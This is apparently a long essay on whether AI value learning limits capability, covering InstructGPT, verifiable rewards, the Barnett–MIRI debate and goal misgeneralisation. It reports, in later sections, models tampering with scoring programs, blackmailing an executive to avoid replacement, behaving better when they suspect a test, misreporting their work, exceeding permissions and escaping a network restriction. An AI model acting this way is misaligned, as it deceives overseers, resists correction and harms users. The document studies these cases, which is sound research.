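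Suppose each token a player puts into the common fund returns 0.6 to the player and 0.8 to the partner, and only money matters (θ_m = 1). For each token, the player loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.8. With θ_a = 0.5, contributing is worth 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the player should contribute. With θ_a = 0, contributing is worth −0.4, so the player should keep the token.

In the decision tasks, all three models had a θ_a of about one half, as if they cared about total earnings and not about who received them. In the games, θ_a was close to zero, and concern for the environment was also substantially lower. Because different weights can lead to the same action, Abels and colleagues used the weights from the decision tasks to predict the models' choices in the final round of each game, when there were no later rounds to plan for. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves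 than those weights predicted.

The wording of the tasks may explain part of this. Whatever a model values, it may respond differently to a donation to a climate charity than to abstract environmental units in a game. The games can also obscure preferences. When Abels and colleagues instructed the models to care only about the environment, the estimated θ_env was 0.99 in the shared-loss game but 0.42 in the resource game. It should have been 1 in both. The models may not have followed the instruction in the resource game, but restraint in that game can also earn money, so it is partly consistent with a player who wants money.

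Both studies limit what anyone can conclude from consistent choices. A ranking that predicts 94% of a model's choices summarises its answers to that kind of question well, but it may not predict what the model does elsewhere. The same is true of a reward model that accurately predicts people's comparisons, because it summarises how they choose between two finished answers. People may be more consistent than language models, and Abels and colleagues note that experiments with human participants have validated the economists' tasks. But that validation came from observing people in other settings, and accurately predicting more comparisons of the same kind could not have provided it. The game data partly passed such a test, because the weights and habits that Abels and colleagues estimated in one game had some power to predict choices in the others.

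## Whether poor value learning holds back capable AI

Companies that sell AI systems run into the same faults as these experiments, and several researchers have argued that they will have to cure them before they can get much further. The argument has three steps:

1. Many useful tasks have goals that nobody can write down.
2. A system that pursues the wrong goal isn't useful.
3. Developers therefore have to solve value learning in order to make progress.

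If the argument is right, that is partly reassuring, because developers will deal with badly wrong goals along the way for their own reasons.

### Robots, products and prompts

In a short essay for Edge, Russell puts the argument in commercial terms. He complains that AI, like operations research and economics, treats the goal as given from outside, so when a machine does something stupid, its designers can reply that its decisions were excellent and only the goal was wrong. He thinks machines need to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works. He expects this to matter soon, because household robots and driverless cars will have to share many human values. His reasons for optimism include "solid economic incentives" and plenty of data on what people do and how others react. He also thinks that learning values is not intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world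 works.

*Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016) argues that if one badly designed robot cooks the family cat, the domestic robot industry will be out of business. This gives the industry as a whole a powerful incentive to prevent such failures, but the incentive is weaker for each firm. A manufacturer that saves money on testing keeps all the savings, but shares the loss with its competitors when customers stop buying robots.

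In AI Impacts' August 2019 interview *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, Gleave said that many commercially valuable applications would require developers to solve some of the problems that safety researchers worry about. Researchers were already finding tasks they couldn't write a reward function for, and had turned to imitation learning. He expected them to solve narrow versions of these problems first and broader ones as AI advanced.

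Gleave did not think this was enough to rely on. He gave only a 20–30% chance that ordinary research would solve the safety problem. He expected the field to neglect reliability until it faced strong commercial or outside pressure. He thought self-driving cars had a reasonably good safety record, but noted that their risks are very obvious.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher sceptical of the classic arguments for AI risk, argued in a 2020 interview that AI systems' goals and abilities improve together. He was responding to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Even if that is true of the machines that could exist, he argued, it is weak evidence about the ones engineers will build. For example, an engineer who rewards a cleaning robot only for removing dust will see it knocking over vases long before it is clever enough to be dangerous,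 and will have to improve its goal to get a better cleaning robot.

John Wentworth applied the argument to language models the same year, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3. GPT-3 only continued the text it was given, so a user who wanted a summary had to write an opening that a summary would naturally follow, often with a few finished examples. Wentworth saw this as a problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people want. On his account, a model's ability is how closely its text resembles what people would write next, while alignment concerns whether that human text would be what the user wants.

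He thought GPT-3 was still limited mainly by its ability, which developers knew how to improve by adding data and computing power. They had no comparable method for improving alignment, so he expected alignment to become the main limit. He also expected alignment to get harder once models surpassed people in some field, because a program trained to continue human writing isn't trained to write what no human could.

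One critic worried that "the alignment problem" would come to mean any gap between a current system and an ideal one. Wentworth replied that a failure doesn't count as an alignment failure if a better predictor would fix it. This condition makes his version of the argument testable.

### A small model that people preferred

OpenAI soon ran something close to a test of whether poor value learning holds back capable AI. Fortune (2022) reported that the company had not yet built the general AI it was aiming for but already had an alignment problem with its only commercial product, which gave customers access to GPT-3.

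Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe OpenAI's remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, most of which the contractors had also written. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, using the contractors' rankings of the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers. They called the resulting model InstructGPT.

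The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Better prompts therefore made up part of the difference, as Wentworth's account would predict, but far from all of it.

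In one published example, the prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. On the internet, one writing exercise often follows another, so a better predictor might have made the same mistake. GPT-3's response was therefore an alignment failure by Wentworth's criterion.

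The remedy also took little computation. The two training stages for the largest InstructGPT used about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that, for their customers' tasks, investing in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

Training on instructions alone didn't produce the gain, so data on what customers asked for and which answers people liked evidently helped. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks with instructions attached. They compared these models and InstructGPT with a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to this version 73% of the time, but preferred the models trained on the public collections less than 30% of the time.

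All this is good evidence that poor value learning limited how much use people could get from GPT-3, but not that it limited what OpenAI could build, because OpenAI had already built GPT-3 without any such feedback. Training on feedback lowered the scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though mixing ordinary text back into the training recovered most of the loss. Some critics said that InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3 but no better aligned. That is fair if "capable" means able to do more tasks on request, but this definition makes it almost trivially true that value learning limits capability.

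The test also favoured InstructGPT somewhat, because most of the prompts came from customers using an earlier version of it and so were written for a model that follows instructions. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests the result was not limited to the people who trained it.

InstructGPT needed to learn very little about human values to achieve this. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, not with "human values". They suspect the model hedged too much because they had told the contractors to reward humility. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that this could not be predicted accurately. It also usually followed harmful instructions,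 and when the prompt asked for toxic text, it wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

OpenAI therefore behaved as Russell predicted. Its customers complained, and it fixed the problem within two years of GPT-3's release. One of Wentworth's critics had said that a few months' work on the product would probably be enough. But the speed of the fix weakens the reassuring conclusion, because a company that can remove the obstacle to sales with 40 contractors and 2% more computing power has no commercial reason to solve the much harder problems of learning people's values.

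### Tasks that a program can mark

Wentworth also worried that a program trained on human writing couldn't surpass people, but there turned out to be a partial solution that doesn't require a better understanding of people. Developers can train a model on verifiable rewards, which are signals that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or a maths answer matches the known one.

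Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a problem and four are correct. A correct solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Each correct solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training makes solutions like the correct ones more likely and solutions like the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. Nobody has to say which solution they prefer. If all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems the model can already solve occasionally.

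In an unusually clear example from January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a pretrained language model with a version of this method, using only rewards that a program could compute. The share of problems the model solved on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This improvement didn't come from any new information about what people want. However, the model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, so the result doesn't show that data about people are unnecessary.

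Scores have risen a great deal since then. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In software, the testing organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Its estimate was one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026.

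Companies don't publish enough about their training to show how much of this progress came from verifiable rewards, and larger models and better data must have contributed. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that developers can't build capable systems until they solve value learning. The argument's first step holds for many tasks, but a large and valuable group has goals that someone can write down. Gleave had noticed the pattern by 2019, when the systems that beat people at Go and StarCraft had precisely specified objectives.

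A verifiable reward is a hand-written goal, so it can go wrong in the same way as the reward for removing dust. Suppose a developer checks a sorting program with ten lists. A program that stores the ten sorted lists will pass every test but fail to sort any other list. The developer can add more tests, but the tests will still leave out things users care about, such as whether a colleague can read the code.

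DeepSeek's model solved problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. The company added a reward for using one language, even though this slightly lowered the model's scores. It later used reward models trained on human preferences to make the model's answers more helpful and less harmful. DeepSeek thus built the ability first and dealt with readers' wishes afterwards, an order that Garfinkel's argument suggests is unlikely.

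A weaker version of the argument may still be right. No program can reliably mark a letter of condolence or a plan for someone's retirement, so models may improve more slowly at such tasks than at mathematics. The difference will be smaller if the skills they learn from verifiable rewards carry over to these tasks.

### Good enough to sell

The second step of the argument, that a system with the wrong goal isn't useful, doesn't specify who it must be useful to. The customer who pays for a system may not be the person it affects. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a business that wants a language model to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which isn't necessarily what those people want. The business would buy a model that learned its wishes perfectly, even though that model would serve the users badly.

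According to Slate Star Codex, Russell's own book traces present-day problems, including those at Facebook, to systems that optimise one easily described quantity instead of the full range of what people value. On this account, Facebook grew without first correcting its mistaken goal, so such a goal does not always make a product useless.

Even when the customer and the user are the same person, a product can fail too rarely to put anyone off. Suppose an assistant does something seriously unwelcome once in 10,000 tasks. Someone who gives it five tasks a day will see this about once every five and a half years, and may never connect it with a fault in the assistant's goals. With ten million such users, it happens 5,000 times a day. Each customer still has good reason to keep paying, and the problem won't show up in the company's sales figures.

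If a robot cooked a cat, the harm would be shocking and its cause clear, so one case might be enough to ruin an industry. Companies have the strongest commercial incentive to prevent failures that are frequent or spectacular, and only a weak one to prevent failures that are rare, hard to trace or harmful mainly to people other than the customer.

A fault can also become more serious without becoming more frequent. Russell concedes in Edge that nobody yet understands how much better decision-making increases the damage from small errors in a machine's values. If an assistant can only draft emails, being slightly too reluctant to ask permission makes it a nuisance. If it can also spend money and run programs on other people's computers, the same reluctance can do a lot of damage.

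### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to GPT-6 Astra planned for release that October, because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). In some tests, the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking with the user, and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

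In other respects, the new model was better than its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. It wrote better, did more complex jobs on its own and was less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in building a model that respects its limits but keeps working when a task gets difficult.

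That month, OpenAI had also stopped a training run after an agent got past a restriction on its internet access, and had paused training, evaluation and other work with tools for its most capable systems, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes. OpenAI says this incident is separate from the shelved release. Earlier, in the summer, agents from more than one company broke into outside systems during tests. OpenAI then suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

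None of this supports the claim that developers can't build capable systems without solving value learning. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than the model it was meant to replace, but worse at staying within its limits. Garfinkel's cleaning robot example suggests that a more capable model is unlikely to behave worse.

The shelved release supports the claim that such faults can keep a finished system out of use. OpenAI had a better product and decided not to sell it because of the harm the model might do. The case is also evidence that a system can be both capable and unsafe.

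The pauses suggest that safety problems can limit capability indirectly, since a company that stops training also stops improving its models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI has written that the industry has not "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But this kind of limit depends on a company deciding to stop, and one that was less worried or had worse tests could carry on training. In this case the limit is also likely to be temporary, because OpenAI intends to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

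OpenAI was also under pressure from politicians, so the episode doesn't show that customers alone will make companies careful. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for that week, and Florida's attorney general was suing the company. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these influenced the decision. They also wouldn't hear about a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, because the model would have gone on sale.

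### Whether the fault lay in learning values

OpenAI may not have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a failure of value learning at all. The trade-off that Jain described does depend on what users want. Suppose an agent is preparing a report and could finish it by buying access to a database. The finished report is worth 10 points to the user, stopping to ask costs 1 point in delay, and a purchase the user didn't want costs 30. If q is the probability that the user would object, then on average

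buying without asking is worth 10 − 30q, and

asking first is worth 10(1 − q) − 1 = 9 − 10q,

because the agent finishes the report only if the user agrees. Asking is better whenever q is above 5%. At q = 10%, asking is worth 8 points and going ahead is worth 7. At q = 2%, going ahead is worth 9.4 and asking 8.8, so an agent that always asked would annoy the user for no good reason.

To get this right, the agent needs good estimates of how likely the user is to object and how much they would mind. Both are facts about what one person wants, so an agent that gets them wrong has a value learning problem, though a narrow one. The error would be the same kind that Sadigh's car makes when it stops for a plastic bag, except that the car is too cautious.

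Training could produce the same behaviour in a model whose estimates were perfect. If the training signal counts only finished reports, buying without asking scores 10 and asking scores 10(1 − q), so asking never scores higher. Training would then push the model to buy without asking, which would make it look less lazy. The fault would be in the reward, which left out permission, just as the cleaning robot's reward left out the vase. The reported results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The model became both more persistent and less careful about its limits, and at the end of September OpenAI was still investigating the root cause.

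Learning from behaviour is even less relevant if the user has stated the limit. An agent told "don't spend any money" does not need to infer whether the user would approve of the purchase. Little study of human values is needed to know that people also want a truthful account of what an agent has done for them. A model might still give false accounts if, during training, people or programs rewarded reports of success that they could not check. In that case, developers would need to improve the checking rather than give the model more information about what users want.

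An agent's discovery of a gap in a network restriction was yet another kind of cause, and it led to the pause in training. Closing the gap is a computer security problem. An agent that gave enough weight to its developers' wishes might have left the gap alone, but the developers wouldn't want to rely on its restraint.

OpenAI plans to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget. This could work whether the model had misjudged users or had learned to go ahead even if they would object, so success wouldn't reveal the cause. A more informative test would be to ask the model, before it acts, whether the user would object. If its predictions are poor, it needs better information about users. If they are accurate and it goes ahead anyway, more of the usual demonstrations and comparisons would mostly teach it what it can already predict.

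## Knowing what people value and acting on it

Asking a model whether the user would object helps only if the model knows the answer. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had become fairly good at such questions, and that this should make Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger less pessimistic about AI. All three are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

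Barnett's argument concerns what he calls the value identification problem, which is to produce a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is, with roughly the judgement of an ordinary person. The designer of the cleaning robot had to remember the vase and decide that breaking it should lose 100 points. With GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, a designer could instead describe the clean floor and the broken vase and ask whether this was a good result. A program can send that question and turn the reply into a score.

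Barnett distinguished such a function from understanding alone. A machine that understood people's values might lie about them or stay silent, in which case a designer couldn't use that understanding. GPT-4 gives its judgements openly and usually carries out a request as the user meant it. Barnett did not claim that it cared about human values, or that the value identification problem was completely solved. But he expected models would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do, and he offered to bet on it.

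A year later he restated the point without arguing over who had said what. He wrote that around 2015, many people who worried about AI expected designers to give a general AI a goal, which it would follow so literally that the result would be disastrous. Language models mostly don't behave like this. People still compare AI to literal-minded wish-granters, though, and *AIs as Modern Genies* applies the old stories about the gap between stated and intended wishes to current systems.

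Some researchers now consider the matter largely settled. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the developers of irl-benchmark, left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He told Transformer, for *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), that pretraining on human data produces something that "understands human values fairly innately now". In the same article, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, goes further and credits pretraining with giving models humanlike motivations. Imitating human text could plausibly produce both understanding and humanlike motivations, but evidence that a model understands people is not evidence of what motivates it.

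### The reply from MIRI

Yudkowsky's reply centred on this distinction. In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he wrote that since 1996 he had never thought that predicting what a person would approve of would be hard for a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than people. The hard part, he said, was giving it the right goals. A robot might predict perfectly that its owner will be upset about the vase, and use the prediction only to choose a time when the owner is out.

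In 2024, Yudkowsky supposed that specifying what people want might take a few tens of thousands of bits, where each bit answers one yes-or-no question. He used 13,333 bits as his example. A machine that can predict all 13,333 answers has them among its beliefs, but someone still has to get them into whatever decides its actions. He compares this gap to the one the philosopher David Hume saw between statements about what is and what ought to be.

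One commenter suggested that language models make this second job smaller because a designer no longer has to transfer thousands of bits. Instead, a few lines of code could tell the machine to call GPT and ask what is good. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his view. Another participant objected that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem. Bensinger likewise asked what anyone gains by asking an AI instead of a person.

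Unlike a person on the phone, a language model inside the system could have the background to the decision and answer a million questions a day. These are real gains in convenience, but they don't ensure that the machine will follow the advice, or that it won't search for ways to get a favourable answer to a bad plan.

Soares objects that sensible answers to everyday dilemmas aren't good enough. He thinks the hard part of specifying values is singling out aims that remain good when something very capable pursues them. Suppose a language model rates 999 plans in 1,000 correctly but rates the remaining one, a disaster, above every good plan. A planner that picks the highest-rated of ten plans will choose a disaster about 1% of the time. With 1,000 plans the figure is 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99%.

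Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement. He points out that Yudkowsky has said he isn't asking for perfect goals, only for an AI that doesn't kill everyone. But the arithmetic suggests that even this aim could require a very accurate function if a powerful planner searches for whatever the function rates highest. The function can be much less accurate if the system considers only a few ordinary plans, which is closer to how people were using GPT-4 in 2023.

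### What the earlier texts claimed

Barnett and his critics both appeal to the older literature on the complexity of value. Arbital's *Complexity of value* uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, and claims that nobody could encode it in one page of Python. This claim is about the length of a program, as is the Kolmogorov complexity that Armstrong and Mindermann used, and it leaves open whether a machine could learn the list.

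Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is the text they argue over most. In it, someone in a wheelchair wants to save their mother from a burning building. They have a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes a specified outcome happen by resetting time until it does. It doesn't take instructions in English, so they give it a photograph of their mother and ask for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If they add a rule against explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

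The essay supports Yudkowsky's account of it. The story is about how much a goal has to contain before it is safe to pursue. It can't be about a machine that misunderstands people, because the Outcome Pump has no mind and makes no predictions about them. Soares is more explicit in his paper on value learning, where he warns that a system clever enough to work out its operators' intentions must also be built to pursue them.

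Other passages fit Barnett's reading better. In the same paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Bensinger replies that this refers to finding the preferences inside an AI's model of the world and connecting them to the AI's goals, which is harder than getting sensible answers out of the AI. That is a fair reading of the paragraph, but it works less well for a 2017 Arbital page describing a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value. According to the page, such a function would probably solve "the whole problem", and nobody had yet proposed one that survived criticism. Barnett's function is a rougher version of this, with the judgement of an ordinary person.

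The strongest evidence for Barnett's view concerns timing. In an old online discussion, Yudkowsky considered a planning program that tells people what effects its plans would have. He asked whether the program would know that music is valuable enough to mention if a plan for rescuing his grandmother would destroy her music collection. He treated this as a large problem of understanding what people want. GPT-3 could probably have handled it, yet could not have taken over the world. In 2010 Yudkowsky also praised the remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky did not expect such language ability so early.

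Yudkowsky is right that he never doubted a superintelligence would understand people, and Barnett explicitly says he isn't accusing him of doubting it. But Barnett is right that the MIRI researchers expected a usable account of human values to be harder to get than it was, and to arrive later. The timing matters because developers can use a model's understanding of values in training while the model is still too weak to do great harm. How much easier this makes alignment depends on whether training can turn that understanding into a goal, and we can't settle that from the old texts.

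Barnett has pressed his critics to name observations that would prove them wrong. He asked whether it would count against Yudkowsky if a model could do remote jobs for months at the level of a very able person, carry out instructions as intended, and still let people shut it down. In return, Soares proposed asking a model trained only on data up to 1990 what superintelligent machines should do. He doesn't expect it to propose that they work out what people would want on reflection, though he says this tests the relevant ability only indirectly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the challenge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), an essay prompted by Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

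### Locating values inside a model

Wentworth took a position between these two in the 2020 discussion of his essay on GPT-3. He agreed that a good predictor may contain a concept of human values, but he thought the hard part was finding that concept in order to use it as a goal. As an extreme case, he imagined a model that tracks some people at the lowest physical level. It would predict everything they do, so it would contain everything about their values, but no part of it would be labelled "what this person wants".

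His critic replied that engineers routinely solve this problem with transfer learning. They take a network that has learned from a huge number of photographs and train it on a fairly small set labelled "dog" or "not dog", so that it uses what it has already learned about fur and ears. The critic argued that if a few labels are enough to pick out dogs, they should also be enough to pick out values.

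Wentworth answered that human values are more abstract than dogs. To learn them, a network needs a concept of a human and then a concept of humans wanting things, which is a different sort of model from one that recognises shapes. Training rewards prediction, and more detailed, lower-level descriptions usually predict better. Networks use abstractions partly because they lack the computing power to work from physics. He thought the right concept might well appear over a wide range of network sizes, but that nobody had a good way to tell whether it had.

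The critic found this inconsistent, since Wentworth had said earlier that a learner could easily end up with some notion of human values. The critic also suggested checking the result on labelled examples held back from training, but this check would not catch a mistake that comes from the labels themselves. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner looks at photographs of 1,000 rooms and marks each as good or bad. In five of them the robot has swept the dust under the rug, and the owner, who can't see it, marks the room as good. The concept "what the owner wants" then predicts 995 of the labels, while "what the owner approves of in a photograph" predicts all 1,000. The held-back labels come from the same owner, so the wrong concept would fit them better too.

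This supports Wentworth's claim that the problem can't be reduced to prediction. It doesn't show that dogs are fundamentally different from values, because an owner who mistook five wolves for dogs would cause the same trouble. The trouble is worse with values in practice, because mistakes about them are usually harder to discover than mistaking a wolf for a dog. Since 2020 the critic's optimism has held up well for ordinary use, where a plain English question identifies a concept of what the user wants that is good enough for writing an email. Wentworth's worry applies to cases where what people approve of differs from what benefits them and the person judging can't tell.

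### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Even with a correct reward function, training can produce a policy that pursues a different goal, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In a new setting, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for a goal that coincided with the reward only during training.

Lauro Langosco and others published a clear demonstration in 2022, using CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin, and must jump over gaps and avoid enemies on the way. They trained it on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right. In the test levels, they put the coin somewhere else. The agent still jumped the gaps and avoided the enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

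They separately counted how often the agent died or got stuck, which shows a lack of skill, and how often it reached the end without the coin, which shows the wrong goal. Reaching the end without the coin became less common when they placed the coin at random in some of the training levels.

The reward function in this experiment was already correct, so better value learning could not have improved it. The 100,000 levels fitted both "get the coin" and "go to the right", just as the commuter's trips fitted several sets of preferences, and another 100,000 levels of the same kind would have done the same. The remedy was a more varied set of levels. Designers can easily create one when they know which two goals the agent might confuse, but they are less likely to think of every such pair for an assistant that handles email, money and code.

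The CoinRun agent's competence also makes the fault harder to notice, because the agent looks purposeful throughout. In the MAGICAL tests, by contrast, robots that met a new layout often froze or drove off in the wrong direction, and anyone watching could see that something was wrong.

Language models can misgeneralise in a similar way. Also in 2022, Rohin Shah and others gave DeepMind's model Gopher example conversations in which the program asks the user for two unknown quantities and then works out a sum. When they then gave it a sum with no unknowns, it sometimes asked a needless question anyway, such as what 6 was. It had apparently learned to ask a question before answering, even when it already had all the numbers.

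### Stating a norm and breaking it

The CoinRun agent almost certainly did not know what its designers wanted, but language models often do, and in several tests they have acted against what they knew people wanted. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had sometimes raised its score on programming and research tasks by interfering with the scoring program instead of doing the work. It did so in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, where it could often see how the scoring worked, and in under 1% of runs on a larger set. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour was what the user had intended, and it answered no every time.

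Knowing more about users' wishes would not have fixed this, because o3 gave the right answer when asked. A more likely cause is training on verifiable rewards, which the model earns by passing a test, however it does so. The low rate on the other tasks suggests that the model cheats mainly where it can see an easy way to.

That month, Anthropic also published a test in which 16 models from several companies played an email assistant at a fictional firm. In one version, the assistant learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, and a Google model each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The reasoning of some models described this as unethical before they did it. Explicit instructions not to use such information reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

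Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so these percentages aren't estimates of how often models blackmail people in normal use. In another version, Claude Opus 4 had to classify the situation as real or a test before acting. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real and 6.5% of those it classified as tests. This difference is a problem for tests of conduct, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

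Transformer's 2026 survey of the field lists blackmail, deception and cheating among the results of research meant to provoke misbehaviour. It also cites Amodei's warning that these problems become more likely once systems are more powerful than people, because such systems can take many more actions.

The other evidence from 2026 is less direct. Abels and colleagues found a mismatch between models' choices in simple decisions and their choices in games, but neither set of choices is a statement of what the model thinks is right. OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions in some tests. Public accounts don't establish whether it could have stated those limits correctly, so it is unclear whether it broke a norm it knew.

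Some participants in the debate over *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* doubt that anyone can tell whether a model "really" cares about human preferences. One asked what it would mean to say that GPT-4 only predicts those preferences and doesn't share them, and argued that success in changing a model's behaviour is some evidence about its motives. Vojta Kovarik asked a more useful question. He grants that current models care about people's preferences, but asks whether they do so robustly, meaning that they have no conflicting concerns, generalise correctly, and still care when they work harder towards their goals. He would be more optimistic if developers could make models that users can't trick into breaking their rules, without adding separate filters.

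On this view, the tests of o3 and Claude Opus 4 are evidence that the models don't care robustly, but they provide little evidence about whether the models care at all. Both models usually followed the norm in ordinary use but broke it when the situation gave them a strong reason to.

### What the benchmarks measure

Tests of knowledge measure how well a system predicts or judges what people want, while tests of conduct record what it does when it can act. Some tests that researchers have used for value learning are neither, because a system can pass them without any information about the goal or because someone has given it the goal.

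| Test | What earns a high score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | picking the answer that one user would prefer | knowledge, mostly of average tastes |
| RewardBench 2 | picking the better answer | knowledge of what makes a good answer, partly just of facts and maths |
| EPIC and STARC | a learned reward function close to the true one | knowledge |
| MAGICAL | doing the demonstrated task in a changed scene | conduct |
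| Liu and colleagues' constraint tasks | earning reward without breaking an unstated rule | conduct |
| House-building with AssistanceZero | saving a person's time without seeing the plan | conduct |
| METR's checks for cheating | doing the task as the user intended | conduct |
| Walking robots whose runs end when they fall | staying upright, which a constant reward can teach | neither |
| FrontierMath | correct answers to given problems | neither |

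Barnett's evidence about moral questions concerns knowledge of what people value, although his point that GPT-4 does what users mean concerns conduct. Success in a test of conduct doesn't prove knowledge, since behavioural cloning does well on several walking robots without representing a goal.

Most of the tests of conduct in the table also give the system little to gain by misbehaving. For example, an assistant that places blocks for a house has no reason to deceive the player. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that a safe AI doesn't need fully human values, but has to behave safely on every input it actually meets that gives it an opportunity to go rogue. If that is right, a high average score over harmless situations is weak evidence of safety, and the situations that matter are those where breaking a norm would help the system reach its goal.

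A benchmark could measure knowledge and conduct together by using the same situations for both. Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks in which it could make a purchase that the user would object to. In separate runs, testers ask it whether the user would object, and it correctly says yes in 90. When it does the tasks, it makes the purchase in 25, including the 10 it misjudged. A test of knowledge alone would score it 90%, and a test of conduct alone 75%. Comparing the results task by task shows that better information about users could prevent 10 of the bad purchases, and that the agent made the other 15 even though it could predict the objection.

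## The case for and against prioritising value learning research

A researcher can try to give agents better information about users, or to make them act on what they already know. The choice depends on how much harm each problem causes, how hard it is and how many people already work on it. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, often combine these considerations by multiplying three factors:

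good done per extra researcher = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more researchers) × (% more researchers per extra researcher)

Most arguments about whether to prioritise value learning research concern its importance, tractability or neglect, though the people who disagree rarely put numbers on all three. To illustrate neglect, suppose two problems are equally important, and enlarging the workforce by 1% produces the same progress on either. If 100 people work on one and 10,000 on the other, an extra person adds 1% to the first workforce and 0.01% to the second, and so does a hundred times as much good on the first.

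### Soares's case and the 2015 priorities

The best-known argument for the importance of value learning is in Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), the last of six reports on MIRI's research agenda. He imagines asking a superintelligent machine to find a process that removes cancer cells from a human body without harming the person. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources, wrecking the biosphere to make room for robotic laboratories, or kidnapping people to experiment on.

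In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested training a program to recognise happiness in people's faces and voices, and building a machine that would produce as much of it as possible. Soares replies that the machine would do best by making huge numbers of tiny mechanical dolls that look happy. With 70 tonnes of material, for example, it could make 1,000 figures the size of an adult or 7 million weighing 10 grams each. Soares thinks that adding rules won't fix such a goal, because each rule blocks one method but the machine still maximises the same count. If the designer insists on real people, the machine can drug them, and if the designer forbids drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

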